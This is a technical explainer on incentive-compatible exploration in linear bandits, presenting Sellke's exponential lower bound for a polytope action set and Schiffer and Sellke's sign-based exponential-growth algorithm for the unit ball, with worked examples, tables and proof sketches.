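Combining the two cases, agent 2 expects ℓ*₁ to be 0.57 × 0.39 = 0.22 and ℓ*₂ to be zero. She expects a reward of 0.22 from A₁ and 0.40 from A₃, so she ignores the recommendation and takes A₃. Noise with variance 1 halves both expected rewards, so she still prefers A₃.

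When ℓ*₁ is positive, increasing it raises the expected reward of A₁ but makes A₁ less likely to be the best action, because the expected reward of A₃ rises 1.8 times as much. If the actions' rewards were independent, a higher expected reward for A₁ would make it more likely to be the best. The principal therefore recommends A₁ most often when ℓ*₁ is barely positive.

Agent 2 would accept A₁ if the recommendation also reflected data on ℓ*₂. If the principal knew ℓ* exactly, an agent recommended A₁ would expect 0.39 from A₁, −0.39 from A₂ and zero from A₃. But after one trial, the smallest eigenvalue of M is zero whichever action agent 1 took. Noiseless trials of both A₁ and A₃ would reveal all of ℓ*, and Thompson sampling would then always recommend the best action.

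## Why can an action set with corners require exponentially many agents?

Thompson sampling becomes BIC once the principal's data cover every direction, but whether myopic agents will supply those data depends on the shape of the action set. The diamond with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) shows why corners can be a serious obstacle.

Suppose an agent expects ℓ* to be (1, m). She expects a reward of 1 from (1, 0), m from (0, 1), and a weighted average of the two from any point on the edge between them, so she takes (1, 0) for every m between −1 and 1. If the principal has weak evidence about ℓ*₂ and its recommendation raises m from 0 to 0.01, she still takes (1, 0), and her reward does not depend on ℓ*₂. On the disc, she would have taken an action with a vertical entry of about 0.01, so her reward would have depended slightly on ℓ*₂. Schiffer and Sellke trace the difficulty to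 corners because a small amount of new information does not change the best action there.

The principal can also make (1, 0) look worse. Suppose ℓ*₁ is uniform between −0.5 and 1, ℓ*₂ is independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and rewards have no noise. Agent 1 takes (1, 0) and reveals ℓ*₁. The principal then recommends (0, 1) to agent 2 whenever ℓ*₁ is at most 0.5. Given that recommendation, both entries of ℓ* have mean zero, so agent 2 is indifferent and follows it. This happens with probability 2/3, so exploration is easy. Exploration becomes very hard when the principal has to make many entries look worse at the same time.

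### A polytope with two tips

Sellke constructed an example in d dimensions in which this takes exponentially many agents. The action set is a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon. It consists of all points x with

10 |x_d| + 2√d × max |xᵢ| ≤ 1

where the maximum is over the first d − 1 entries. In three dimensions this is a pair of pyramids joined at their square base. In general it has two kinds of corner:

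- **Base corners:** the first d − 1 entries are each 1/(2√d) or −1/(2√d), and the last entry is zero. There are 2^(d−1) of them.
- **Tips:** Â = (0, …, 0, 1/10) and −Â.

The entries of ℓ* are independent under the prior. Each of the first d − 1 is uniform between −1/(2√d) and 1/√d, so its mean is 1/(4√d). The last is uniform between −1/√d and 1/√d, so its mean is zero. This prior is r-regular with r = 1/(2√d).

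The best action under the prior is the base corner whose first d − 1 entries are all positive. Call it A₊. Its expected reward is

(d − 1) × 1/(4√d) × 1/(2√d) = (d − 1)/(8d)

or about 1/8. A tip has an expected reward of zero, and even in the best case it earns only 1/(10√d), which is 0.01 when d = 100. But if agents only take corners, the principal can learn about ℓ*_d only from the tips, because every base corner has a last entry of zero.

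Sellke proved that any BIC algorithm certain to have recommended a tip by round T needs T ≥ e^(cd), where c is a positive constant that does not depend on d.

### Comparing obedient agents with agents who refuse

The proof compares two groups of agents. Obedient agents follow every recommendation. Refusers do the same, except that they take A₊ whenever the principal recommends a tip. If the algorithm is BIC, refusing cannot raise an agent's expected reward in any round, so the refusers' expected total reward cannot exceed that of the obedient agents.

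The first time the principal recommends a tip, it has no data on ℓ*_d, so an agent who obeys expects zero reward. An agent who refuses gets the reward of A₊. Since the algorithm is certain to recommend a tip eventually, whatever ℓ* is, this reward averages (d − 1)/(8d) over all cases. Obeying therefore starts with a deficit, which exceeds 1/9 when d ≥ 10.

It can make up the deficit only in later rounds in which a tip is better than A₊. Even a principal that knew ℓ* exactly could gain no more per round than

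E[ max( |⟨ℓ*, Â⟩| − ⟨ℓ*, A₊⟩, 0 ) ]

This is tiny because the reward of A₊ is a sum of d − 1 independent terms and is nearly always close to 1/8. With d = 100, it has a mean of 0.124 and a standard deviation of 0.022, so a tip can beat it only when it is more than five standard deviations below its mean. The probability of this shrinks exponentially with d while the deficit does not shrink, so the number of rounds needed to make up the deficit grows exponentially.

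The table gives approximate values of the quantities in this argument.

| d | Initial deficit | Most that a later round can repay | Agents needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.123 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 270,000 |
| 100 | 0.124 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.4 billion |
| 200 | 0.124 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁶ |

The theorem requires the algorithm to be certain to try a tip, but relaxing this to probability 1/2 would not help much. With d = 100, even if the algorithm tries a tip only in the half of cases where A₊ is worth least, A₊ is still worth about 0.107 on average in those cases. The deficit is then 0.053, and the principal needs about a billion agents.

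### Why exponential growth does not help

When options are unrelated, Sellke and Slivkins overcame tiny starting probabilities of exploration by using each round of exploration to make more exploration possible. The same method applies here, but it is far too slow to explore the corners of the action set.

With d = 100, suppose the principal knows the first 99 entries of ℓ* exactly. To recommend a tip for the first time, it needs a set of cases in which A₊ is worth zero on average. The largest such set has probability of about one in 140 million, because the entries must sum to close to zero or below, while each is negative with probability only 1/3.

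A small starting probability of exploration is not a problem in itself. Trying the base corner that differs from A₊ only in the sign of the first entry loses 0.25/d on average. Once the principal knows ℓ*₁, it can recommend this corner whenever ℓ*₁ is negative, which gains 0.083/d averaged over both signs of ℓ*₁. The gain from past exploration therefore offsets the loss from a third as much new exploration, so the probability of having explored can grow by a third in each phase. Even from one in 140 million, it reaches 1 after about 65 phases, if we ignore noise.

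For a tip, the gain in each phase is at most 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ and the loss from new exploration is 0.124. The probability of having explored can grow by a factor of at most 1 + 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per phase, so doubling it takes more than a billion phases.

### Agents who tolerate a small loss

The bound also holds on the set of corners if the algorithm only has to be 0.01-BIC. With d = 100, the first agent to try a tip loses about 0.124, and the tolerance covers only 0.01, which leaves a deficit of more than 1/9. In later rounds, a tip earns at most 0.01 and the tolerance adds another 0.01, so they can reduce the deficit only if A₊ is worth less than 0.02, a value nearly five standard deviations below its mean. The minimum number of agents falls from 2.4 billion to about 150 million.

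The same argument works for any fixed tolerance below 1/8, although the exponent gets smaller as the tolerance approaches 1/8. With a tolerance of 1/8, the principal could recommend tips from the first round.

### From the corners to the whole polytope

The proof assumes that agents can choose only corners. If they can choose any point of the polytope, the principal could recommend a point near A₊ that leans slightly towards a tip. For exact BIC, Sellke showed that this freedom makes little difference. If a BIC algorithm on the whole polytope achieves γ-spectral exploration within T rounds, there is a BIC algorithm on the corners that does so within T × d rounds. The second algorithm simulates the first:

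1. When the first algorithm recommends a point A, write A as a weighted average of d corners.
2. Recommend these corners to the next d agents, one each.
3. Pick one of their d rewards at random, using the weights as probabilities, and pass it to the first algorithm as the reward of A.

The reward in step 3 has the right average because rewards are linear in the action. If rewards can take only two values, it also has the right distribution.

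The recommendations in step 2 are BIC because A is a best action for an agent who hears "A". Her expected reward from A is the weighted average of her expected rewards from the corners. No corner can be better than A, so each must be exactly as good. An agent who hears only the corner's name knows less, but the corner is still a best action on average over everything that might have led to the recommendation.

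Playing each corner once also provides at least as much data in every direction as playing A once. For any unit vector u, ⟨A, u⟩² is at most the weighted average of the squares ⟨corner, u⟩², which is at most their sum.

A BIC algorithm on the whole polytope therefore needs at least 1/d times as many agents as one on the corners. With d = 100, this lower bound is still about 24 million agents. Conversely, a BIC algorithm on the corners is also BIC on the whole polytope, since a linear reward is always highest at a corner. Sellke notes that the simulation works for any convex polytope.

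The argument fails for 0.01-BIC, because an action A can have a small loss even when one of the corners it mixes has a large one. For example, the point that is 92% A₊ and 8% Â is worse than A₊ by 0.08 × 0.124, or just under 0.01, so a 0.01-BIC algorithm can recommend it to every agent from the start. Its last entry is 0.008, so each agent adds 0.008² = 0.000064 to the principal's data on the last direction. About 15,600 agents therefore provide as much data on that direction as 100 trials of a tip, whatever the dimension. For this reason, the lower bound with tolerance applies only to the corners.

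### How far the result reaches

Sellke's result concerns one polytope and one prior. Corners alone do not make exploration slow, because a list of unrelated options is also a set of corners, and Sellke and Slivkins showed that for many priors a principal can explore all of them in polynomially many rounds.

The prior matters just as much. If every entry of ℓ* were uniform between −1/√d and 1/√d, agents would expect zero reward from every action. The principal could then recommend the corners on a fixed schedule that ignores all rewards. Agents would learn nothing from these recommendations, so they would follow them, and the principal could collect data on every direction without delay. The original prior makes exploration hard because it gives A₊ a small advantage in each of d − 1 directions, and together these make A₊ almost certain to be better than a tip.

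The bound also counts agents rather than lost reward. With d = 100, the best base corner earns about 0.21 on average, while a tip never earns more than 0.01. The probability that a tip is the best action is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A principal that never tried the tips would therefore add almost nothing to its Bayesian regret. Its frequentist regret could be much worse, because it would lose 0.01 per agent forever in the unlikely case that ℓ* is (0, …, 0, 0.1).

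A principal that can pay for the first data avoids the problem, since about 0.124 per trial is enough to make an uninformed agent accept a tip. Without payments, changing the action set to the unit ball also avoids it, because Schiffer and Sellke's algorithm then needs only polynomially many agents under the same prior.

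## How does a curved action set help?

On the unit ball, even a weak signal tilts an agent's action slightly towards a new direction, whereas on the diamond it would leave her at the corner. Schiffer and Sellke built their algorithm on this difference. The tilt makes the agent's reward depend slightly on the new direction, so the principal can use that reward to produce a stronger signal, which tilts the next agents' actions further, and so on.

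### The best action given a signal

Let ψ be any signal the principal can compute from past actions, past rewards and its own random draws, and let m = E[ℓ* | ψ] be the mean belief of someone who knows ψ. On the unit ball, the exploit step has a simple formula:

recommended action = m / |m|

where |m| is the length of m. If m is zero, every action looks equally good, and the principal recommends some action fixed in advance.

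The proof that this is BIC has two steps. First, consider an agent who knows ψ. She expects ⟨A′, m⟩ from an action A′. This is at most |A′| × |m|, which is at most |m| because |A′| ≤ 1. The action m/|m| is worth exactly |m| to her, so it is the best.

Second, the real agent hears only the recommendation A. As in any exploit step, A is a best action for every signal that leads to it, so it is also best on average over those signals.

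The proof puts no condition on ψ, so the principal can base the recommendation on as little of its data as it likes, even a single bit such as whether some average was positive.

Curvature also means that an agent loses little reward from a small tilt. On a sphere, the loss from an action is exactly proportional to its squared distance from the best one, as *A Unified Optimism-Agnostic Framework for Linear Bandits over Spherical Action Sets* (2026) notes. An agent with mean belief (1, 0.01) who takes (0.99995, 0.01) instead of (1, 0) gives up 0.00005 on the first entry and expects to gain 0.0001 from the second. On Sellke's polytope, the first agent to try a tip gives up about 0.124 and expects to gain nothing.

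Curvature has a similar effect in ordinary linear bandits, where nobody can refuse a recommendation. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Banerjee and colleagues that, when the action set is curved around the best action, any algorithm with regret of order √T also collects data of order √T in every direction. This happens because the algorithm's actions keep shifting with its estimates. When the actions are well separated, the data may grow only like log T. But the result applies to algorithms that already have low regret, which a principal with myopic agents must first achieve.

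### Turning a tilt into a signal

Suppose d = 2 and everyone knows that ℓ*₁ is 1, while ℓ*₂ has a standard normal prior. Rewards have normal noise with variance 1. Agents who act on the prior alone take (1, 0), which reveals nothing about ℓ*₂.

Now suppose that some weak signal has already led agents to take an action with a second entry of 0.001. Call the size of this entry the tilt, ε. The principal repeats the following phase:

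1. Recommend the same tilted action to nine agents.
2. Average their rewards and subtract √(1 − ε²), the part that comes from ℓ*₁.
3. If the nine agents were tilted downwards, reverse the sign of the result. What remains is εℓ*₂ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/3.
4. Make an exploit step for the next nine agents, using only the sign of this corrected average.

The third step is necessary because a downward tilt reverses how the rewards depend on ℓ*₂. If ℓ*₂ is negative, agents who tilt downwards earn more than expected, and agents who tilt upwards earn less. Without this correction, the next agents could not use the sign to decide whether to tilt up or down, since good rewards are equally likely to come from an upward tilt with a positive ℓ*₂ and from a downward tilt with a negative one. Schiffer and Sellke's pseudocode leaves the correction implicit.

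The next agents' mean belief follows from two facts about normal variables. The corrected average and ℓ*₂ have correlation

ρ = 3ε / √(1 + 9ε²)

and the mean of one variable given the other is linear, with slope ρ when both have variance 1, as Lancaster University's *The Bivariate Normal Distribution* shows. A standard normal variable averages 0.798 when it is positive. So if the corrected average is positive, the agents' mean belief about ℓ*₂ is

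0.798 × 3ε / √(1 + 9ε²)

and if it is negative, their mean belief is minus this number. For small ε this is about 2.4ε. The exploit step divides by the length of the mean belief, which is close to 1 at first, so the new tilt is about 2.4 times the old one.

| Agents | Tilt | Chance that their rewards give the right sign | Size of the next group's mean belief about ℓ*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.001 | 50.1% | 0.0024 |
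| 10–18 | 0.0024 | 50.2% | 0.0057 |
| 19–27 | 0.0057 | 50.5% | 0.014 |
| 28–36 | 0.014 | 51% | 0.033 |
| 37–45 | 0.033 | 53% | 0.078 |
| 46–54 | 0.078 | 57% | 0.18 |
| 55–63 | 0.18 | 66% | 0.38 |
| 64–72 | 0.35 | 76% | 0.58 |
| 73 onwards | 0.50 | | |

Agent 20, for example, is told to tilt upwards by 0.0057. She knows the algorithm, so she infers that the corrected average of agents 10 to 18 was positive. She also knows that this sign is right only 50.2% of the time. A tilt of 0.0057 is the best response to such weak evidence, so she follows the recommendation.

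By agent 73 the evidence is much stronger. She expects a reward of 1.16 from the recommended action, compared with 1 from (1, 0). If she knew ℓ* exactly, she would expect 1.35 on average.

### How much time the loop saves

If the principal kept the first nine agents' tilt of 0.001 and collected more rewards, it would need about 1.1 million agents, rather than the loop's 72, to get a signal as strong as the one from agents 64 to 72. The number is so large because the information in a reward is proportional to the square of the tilt.

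The gap widens as the first tilt gets smaller. If the first tilt were 10⁻¹⁷, the loop would need 37 more phases, or 333 more agents, whereas averaging rewards at the first tilt would take about 10³⁴ agents. This matters in high dimensions, where the first tilt may be exponentially small.

The loop also speeds up later data collection. At a tilt of 0.50, about 400 agents provide as much information about ℓ*₂ as 100 trials of (0, 1), while at a tilt of 0.001 it would take 100 million agents.

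The growth slows towards the end of the table because agents can learn only a limited amount from the sign of ℓ*₂. Even if they knew the sign for certain, their mean belief about ℓ*₂ would have size 0.798 and their tilt would be 0.62. With groups of nine, the tilt levels off at 0.57. By then the principal can collect enough data to estimate the size of ℓ*₂ as well.

Sellke and Slivkins's algorithm for unrelated options also relies on exponential growth, but of the probability that the principal has explored an option. An agent who explores still tries the option fully and bears its whole expected loss. When the action set is a ball, every agent explores a little while taking the action that is best for her given what she has heard.

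### Why the principal reveals only the sign

The agents in a group must all keep the same tilt. With n agents per group, each phase multiplies a small tilt by about 0.798 × √n. The tilt therefore shrinks with one agent per group, grows slowly with two, and more than doubles with seven, so a group of nine is large enough for growth.

Because the principal reveals only the sign of the corrected average, the next tilt has the same size whether the sign is positive or negative, and an unlucky average cannot interrupt the tilt's growth. If the principal revealed the whole average, the next tilt would have about the same size on average, but it would be random. If the corrected average were close to zero, the next agents would hardly tilt at all. With groups of nine and a small tilt, the new tilt would be smaller than the old one in 26% of cases.

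Full disclosure would do much worse. Suppose every agent could see all earlier rewards, starting from a mean belief of 0.001 about ℓ*₂. Each agent would choose her own tilt and add one noisy reward to the record, which would multiply the mean belief by about 1 + Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. This factor averages 1, so the belief does not change on average, but a few large values pull that average up. The size of the tilt typically shrinks by about 19% per agent, measured by the geometric mean. In most runs the agents therefore drift back to (1, 0) and never learn ℓ*₂.

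Curvature is not enough on its own. *A Unified Optimism-Agnostic Framework for Linear Bandits over Spherical Action Sets* likewise contrasts the failure of purely greedy play with the success of Thompson sampling and UCB. The principal also has to withhold some of its information and let agents act only on a carefully chosen part.

### The general guarantee

Schiffer and Sellke call the routine that carries out one phase ExponentialGrowth. Two lemmas show that it works for much more general priors. Both concern a signal of the form

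r = εX + noise

where X is the unknown value of ℓ* in the new direction, with mean zero, and the noise is normal, independent and has standard deviation σ. The new direction may be any combination of the original coordinates.

**The belief about the new direction grows.** If ε/σ is small enough, then whatever the sign of r,

| E[ X | sign of r ] | ≥ Var(X) / (2√(2π)) × ε/σ

To see why, suppose X = x. Then r is positive with probability about 1/2 + 0.4 × εx/σ, so positive values of X are slightly more common among the cases with a positive r. Multiplying this probability by x and averaging over the prior gives 0.4 × Var(X) × ε/σ, because the average of x is zero. Dividing by the probability of a positive r, about 1/2, gives an average X of about 0.8 × Var(X) × ε/σ in those cases. The lemma's constant is 0.2, which leaves room for the approximation errors.

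The argument depends on little about the distribution of X beyond its variance. The early growth in the table would be the same if ℓ*₂ were 1 or −1 with equal probability instead of standard normal. The lemma does require X to be sub-gaussian, meaning that very large values are at least about as rare as under some normal distribution.

**Other beliefs barely move.** For any other sub-gaussian quantity Y with mean zero,

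| E[ Y | sign of r ] | ≤ C × ε/σ

where C depends on how widely X and Y can vary. Schiffer and Sellke apply this to the difference between each entry of ℓ* and its prior mean. It is needed because the tilt depends on the length of the whole mean belief. If the signal also made agents expect much more from the directions they already knew, the belief about the new direction could grow while the tilt did not.

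For example, suppose ℓ*₁ is also uncertain, with mean 1, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with ℓ*₂. A positive sign that raises the mean belief about ℓ*₂ from 0 to 0.0024 also raises the mean belief about ℓ*₁, but only from 1 to 1.0012. The change in ℓ*₁ has almost no effect on the tilt.

### From the lemmas to doubling

The lemmas determine how many agents each phase needs. Choose coordinates so that the prior mean of ℓ* lies along the first axis, and let μ be its length. While the signal is weak, each entry of the mean belief moves by at most 1, so the length of the mean belief is at most √d × (μ + 1). The principal therefore chooses a group large enough to make the mean belief in the new direction at least 2√d × (μ + 1) × ε. The new tilt is this value divided by the length of the mean belief, so it is at least 2ε.

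If every direction of ℓ* has a variance of at least c_v, the group size that guarantees this is

L = 32π × d × (μ + 1)² × (1 + S) / c_v²

where S measures the noise from subtracting the explored part of the rewards. In the two-dimensional example this would be 804 agents, with d = 2, μ = 1, a variance of 1 for ℓ*₂ and S = 0. Seven are enough in reality, so the constants in the proof are far from tight. But the formula is polynomial in d, and it does not depend on how small the current tilt is.

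The factor (μ + 1)² reflects a real difficulty. If ℓ*₁ were 5 instead of 1 in the example, the same mean belief about ℓ*₂ would tilt the action only a fifth as much. With groups of nine, the tilt would then halve in each phase, and the principal would need groups of 158 to double it.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the principal knows ℓ*₁ exactly. In general, it has only noisy data on the directions it has explored. It writes the explored part of the current action as a weighted sum of earlier actions, then subtracts the same weighted sum of their rewards from the current reward. This removes the explored part on average, whatever its true value, but adds the noise in the old rewards. S is the sum of the squared weights. If the principal had only unused rewards from (1, 0) instead of knowing ℓ*₁ exactly, S would be about 1, and the principal would need 18 new agents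 and 18 old rewards per phase for the same growth.

With more than two dimensions, several directions may be unexplored at once. A signal about one can also change beliefs about the others, which is one reason for the factor d in the group size. The guarantee holds only while the signal is weak, so the algorithm stops doubling when the tilt reaches a threshold that shrinks like 1/√d. It then repeats the tilted action to collect data.

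The example also starts with a tilt of 0.001, which the loop cannot produce by itself. Each phase multiplies the current tilt, so if agents start at exactly (1, 0), there is no tilt to multiply and their rewards contain no information about ℓ*₂. The principal has to create the first tilt by occasionally making the known directions look worthless.

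## How does the algorithm for the unit ball explore every direction?

Doubling works once some tilt exists. The full algorithm of Schiffer and Sellke also needs a way to create the first tilt in a direction no agent has tried, and a rule for deciding which directions still lack data.

As before, the prior mean of ℓ* lies along the first axis, so agents who act on the prior choose e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0). The algorithm keeps a list of actions and recommends each one to κ agents. The matrix M is the sum of A ⊗ A over the list, counting each listed action once, and λ is a small target fixed in advance.

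1. Recommend e₁ to κ agents and put it on the list.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of M. If all of them are at least λ, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at least λ. The directions they span form the explored space, and everything perpendicular to it is unexplored.
4. Use one agent to create an action with a tiny tilt into the unexplored space. This routine is InitialExploration.
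5. Recommend the tilted action to a group of agents, and use the sign of their corrected average reward to find an action with at least twice the tilt. Repeat this, the ExponentialGrowth routine, until the tilt exceeds √λ.
6. Recommend the resulting action to κ agents, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Every recommendation is an exploit step based on at most one bit of information, so the whole algorithm is exactly BIC. Agents in step 1 act on the prior alone, the agent in step 4 acts on whether a certain event has happened, and everyone else acts on the sign of a number.

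### Creating the first tilt

Suppose d = 2. The first entry of ℓ* is 1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, and the second is independent and standard normal. Rewards have normal noise with variance 1. The prior mean of ℓ* is (0.98, 0), so the first agents take (1, 0). Assume for now that the principal has learned ℓ*₁ exactly from their rewards.

The principal now needs a way to persuade an agent to choose (0, 1). It defines a random event that always happens if ℓ*₁ is −1, and happens with probability 1/99 if ℓ*₁ is 1. Each case contributes 0.01 to the event's probability, for a total of 0.02. If the event happens, the principal recommends (0, 1), and otherwise (1, 0).

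An agent who is recommended (0, 1) infers that the event has happened. Given the event, ℓ*₁ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so its expected value is zero, and the expected value of ℓ*₂ is still zero. Every action in the disc therefore looks equally good to her, and she follows the recommendation. An agent who is recommended (1, 0) infers that ℓ*₁ is 1 and willingly takes that action.

In 98% of cases, though, nobody has tried the new direction, and the algorithm still has to go on. The principal therefore produces a number R in every case:

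- If the event happened and ℓ*₁ is 1, R is the agent's reward.
- If the event happened and ℓ*₁ is −1, R is her reward with probability 1/99, and otherwise a random draw from a standard normal distribution.
- If the event did not happen, R is also a random draw.

Whatever ℓ*₁ is, R is a real reward with probability 1/99. A positive real reward from (0, 1) raises the expected value of ℓ*₂ from 0 to 0.564. The next agents learn only the sign of R, not whether it is a real reward, so a positive sign raises their expected value of ℓ*₂ to 0.564/99 = 0.0057. Their best action has a tilt of 0.0057/0.98, or about 0.006.

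In 98 of 99 cases a coin flip determines the sign of R, and the agents know this. They still tilt their actions in all 99 cases, and a tilted action produces rewards that depend on ℓ*₂ even if no agent has taken (0, 1). InitialExploration thus replaces a small chance of one full trial of (0, 1) with many slight tilts that are certain to happen. Six groups of nine agents, the group size in the earlier doubling example, then raise the tilt to about 0.52.

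If ℓ*₁ were −1 with probability one in a million, the first tilt would be about 10,000 times smaller. Making up for this would take 11 more groups, which is 99 more agents in total.

The second rule for R discards about half of all the real rewards. If the principal kept them all, the first tilt in this example would be twice as large. But discarding them makes the event that R is real independent of ℓ*, which lets Schiffer and Sellke prove for very general priors that the first tilt is at least proportional to the probability that R is real.

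### Why a suitable event exists

With several explored directions, a single event has to make all of them look worthless at once. Let x be the vector of what the principal knows about ℓ* along the explored directions. The principal needs a rule f that assigns each possible x a probability f(x) of triggering the event, such that

E[ x f(x) ] = 0

This equation means that x averages zero given the event. A lemma by Schiffer and Sellke guarantees such a rule if there is a number η between 0 and 1/2 for which

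E[ max(⟨u, x⟩, 0) ] ≥ η for every unit vector u

This means x must have some chance of pointing in every direction. The rule also satisfies f(x) ≥ η / (4 max(|E[x]|, 1)) for every x, so the event has positive probability whatever the principal has learned. In the example, ⟨u, x⟩ is positive with probability 0.01 when u points backwards, so η is 0.01. The lemma then guarantees a probability of at least 0.0025, and the rule above achieves 1/99, or about 0.0101.

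The proof considers the set of all vectors E[x f(x)] that the principal can produce with rules f whose values lie between 0 and 1. This set is convex, since averaging two rules averages their vectors. Suppose it misses some vector w shorter than η. Then a plane separates w from the set, so some unit vector u satisfies ⟨u, E[x f(x)]⟩ ≤ ⟨u, w⟩ < η for every rule f. But the rule that triggers the event exactly when ⟨u, x⟩ is positive gives ⟨u, E[x f(x)]⟩ = E[max(⟨u, x⟩, 0)], which is at least η. This contradiction shows that the set contains every vector shorter than η.

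A rule that produces zero might never trigger the event for some values of x. The principal therefore adds a small constant to the rule, which moves the average slightly away from zero. Because this shift is shorter than η, another rule produces exactly the opposite vector. Averaging the two rules brings the result back to zero and gives every x a positive chance of triggering the event.

If the entries of ℓ* are correlated, the event can change what the agent expects in the unexplored directions. When it does, she is no longer indifferent, but her mean belief lies entirely in the unexplored space, so the exploit step sends her there anyway.

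### Working from noisy estimates

The principal never knows x exactly, so it applies the rule to z, its posterior mean of x given estimates from past rewards. This is the right quantity because when an agent learns that the event has happened, her expectation of x becomes the average of z over the event.

With too little data, z hardly ever points in the rare directions. In the example, after a single reward from (1, 0), the posterior mean of ℓ*₁ is negative only if that reward was below −2.3. If ℓ*₁ is −1, this happens with probability about 10%. After ten rewards, the posterior mean is negative with probability above 99%, so the principal can do almost as well as if it knew ℓ*₁.

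For the general proof, suppose that ⟨u, ℓ*⟩ is at least c_d with probability at least p, for every unit vector u. It is then enough that the noise in each estimate has a variance of at most

c_d² / (32 log(4/p))

In the example, with c_d = 1 and p = 0.01, this requires 192 rewards from (1, 0). The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. The same requirement helps determine κ. An explored direction may have an eigenvalue as low as λ, in which case the principal needs about 1/λ times as many rewards from each listed action.

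### Why d tilted actions may not be enough

One might expect the algorithm to finish after d passes, one for each dimension. Schiffer and Sellke give a sequence of actions for which this fails:

- A₁ = (1, 0, 0, …, 0)
- A₂ = (2/√5, −1/√5, 0, …, 0)
- A₃ = (0, 2/√5, −1/√5, 0, …, 0)

and so on up to A_d, which ends in 2/√5, −1/√5. Each action is at a distance of 1/√5, or 0.45, from the space spanned by the earlier ones, so each appears to add a good amount of new information.

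The vector (1, 2, 4, …, 2^(d−1)) has inner product 1 with A₁. Its inner product with every other action is zero, because each entry is twice the one before. Its squared length is (4^d − 1)/3, so the d actions together supply only 3/(4^d − 1) units of data in its direction. With d = 10 this is about 0.000003, so the principal would have to repeat the whole sequence about 350,000 times to get one unit.

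The algorithm would detect this because it checks eigenvalues and does not just count dimensions. It would continue, but it might need exponentially many more passes. Each new unit vector adds exactly 1 to the sum of the eigenvalues, and most of that increase could go to the large ones.

This can happen because a new action also rotates the eigenvectors. After one agent has taken (1, 0), the action (0.8, 0.6) has a squared component of 0.36 in the unexplored direction, but it raises the smaller eigenvalue of M only from 0 to 0.2. If 100 agents had taken (1, 0) first, the smaller eigenvalue would rise to 0.358. An eigenvector with a very large eigenvalue hardly rotates, so almost all of what a new action contributes to other directions goes to the other eigenvalues.

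Schiffer and Sellke prove a lemma that makes this precise. If a new unit vector has a squared component of at least λ in the unexplored space, adding it raises the sum of all eigenvalues below 200d³/λ² by at least λ/2. Eigenvectors with eigenvalues above that threshold can tilt only slightly towards the unexplored space, because tilting further would reduce their eigenvalues by more than the new vector could add. The large eigenvalues therefore gain at most 1 − λ/2 together. Since adding a unit vector raises the sum of all eigenvalues by exactly 1, the smaller ones gain at least λ/2.

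The amounts by which the eigenvalues fall below 200d³/λ² add up to at most 200d⁴/λ² at the start. Every pass either lifts another eigenvalue over this threshold or reduces the total shortfall by at least λ/2. The algorithm therefore stops after at most about 400d⁴/λ³ passes.

### What the prior has to satisfy

The guarantee holds under three conditions on the prior, and they do not include independence:

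- For every unit vector u, ⟨u, ℓ*⟩ is at least c_d with probability at least p.
- For every unit vector u, the variance of ⟨u, ℓ*⟩ is at least c_v.
- For every unit vector u and every t > 0, the probability that |⟨u, ℓ*⟩| is at least t is at most 2 exp(−t²/K²).

The third is the sub-gaussian condition that the growth lemmas already needed.

Without the first condition, exploration can be impossible. Suppose ℓ*₁ is uniform between 0.5 and 2, and ℓ*₂ is independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Agents start with (1, 0), which reveals nothing about ℓ*₂. They know ℓ*₁ is positive and still expect ℓ*₂ to be 0, so they keep choosing (1, 0) whatever the principal learns about ℓ*₁. If ℓ* is (0.5, 1), every agent earns 0.5, although the best action would earn about 1.12. This is the linear version of a case where no agent will try an option because another is always at least as good as the first one's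 expected reward.

The second condition prevents a different problem. Let q be a tiny probability such as e^(−20), about two in a billion. Suppose ℓ*₁ is −1 with probability q and 1 otherwise, and ℓ*₂ is 2 or −2 with probability q each and 0 otherwise. Both can be positive or negative, but the variance of ℓ*₂ is only 8q. When a group of n agents takes an action with a small tilt, the next tilt is about 0.8 × 8q × √n times as large, so a group would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ agents just to stop the tilt from shrinking. The alternative is to make ℓ*₁ look worthless more often, which is equally slow. Schiffer and Sellke give this example for intuition and do not prove a lower bound for it.

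The r-regular priors in Sellke's theorem on Thompson sampling meet all three conditions, with c_d = r/3, p = (r/3)^d, c_v of order r²/d² and K = 1.25. The value of p holds because, for any direction u, the body contains a ball of radius r/3 centred at distance 2r/3 along u, and this ball takes up at least a fraction (r/3)^d of the body's volume.

Many normal priors also qualify. Suppose ℓ* has 100 independent normal entries with variance 0.01, and its mean is e₁. Then ℓ*₁ is −0.1 or less only if it falls at least 11 standard deviations below its mean, which has probability about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. Even so, log(1/p) is only about 64. Schiffer and Sellke prove a version of this for all priors whose log-density has curvature between two positive multiples of d.

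### How many agents it takes

The bound on the number of agents multiplies the number of passes by the number of agents in each. A pass needs about log(1/(c_v c_d p)) doublings, since the first tilt is roughly proportional to p. Each doubling takes a group of order d/(λ c_v²), and collecting κ rewards takes a similar number plus a term for the estimates. Multiplying by d⁴/λ³ passes gives

C × log(1/(c_v c_d p)) × ( d⁵/(λ⁴ c_v²) + d⁴/(λ⁴ c_d²) )

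agents for λ-spectral exploration, where C depends only on K. To reach γ-spectral exploration for a larger γ, the principal runs the algorithm γ/λ times. This yields the main theorem: a BIC algorithm is certain to achieve γ-spectral exploration within a number of rounds that is proportional to γ, polynomial in d, 1/c_v and 1/c_d, and logarithmic in 1/p. The theorem itself has the sum c_v + c_d in a denominator, which would allow a large c_d to make up for a tiny c_v. The detailed bound and the example with the tiny variance show that each constant matters separately.

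The size of the algorithm's target λ has a large effect on the bound. Schiffer and Sellke state that λ is of order c_v/d, but the formula that defines it contains c_v²/d, which is smaller. The table shows both versions for r-regular priors, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | λ of order c_v/d | λ of order c_v²/d |
|---|---|---|
| Size of λ | r²/d³ | r⁴/d⁵ |
| Agents for one run | d²²/r¹² | d³⁰/r²⁰ |
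| Agents for 1-spectral exploration | d²⁵/r¹⁴ | d³⁵/r²⁴ |
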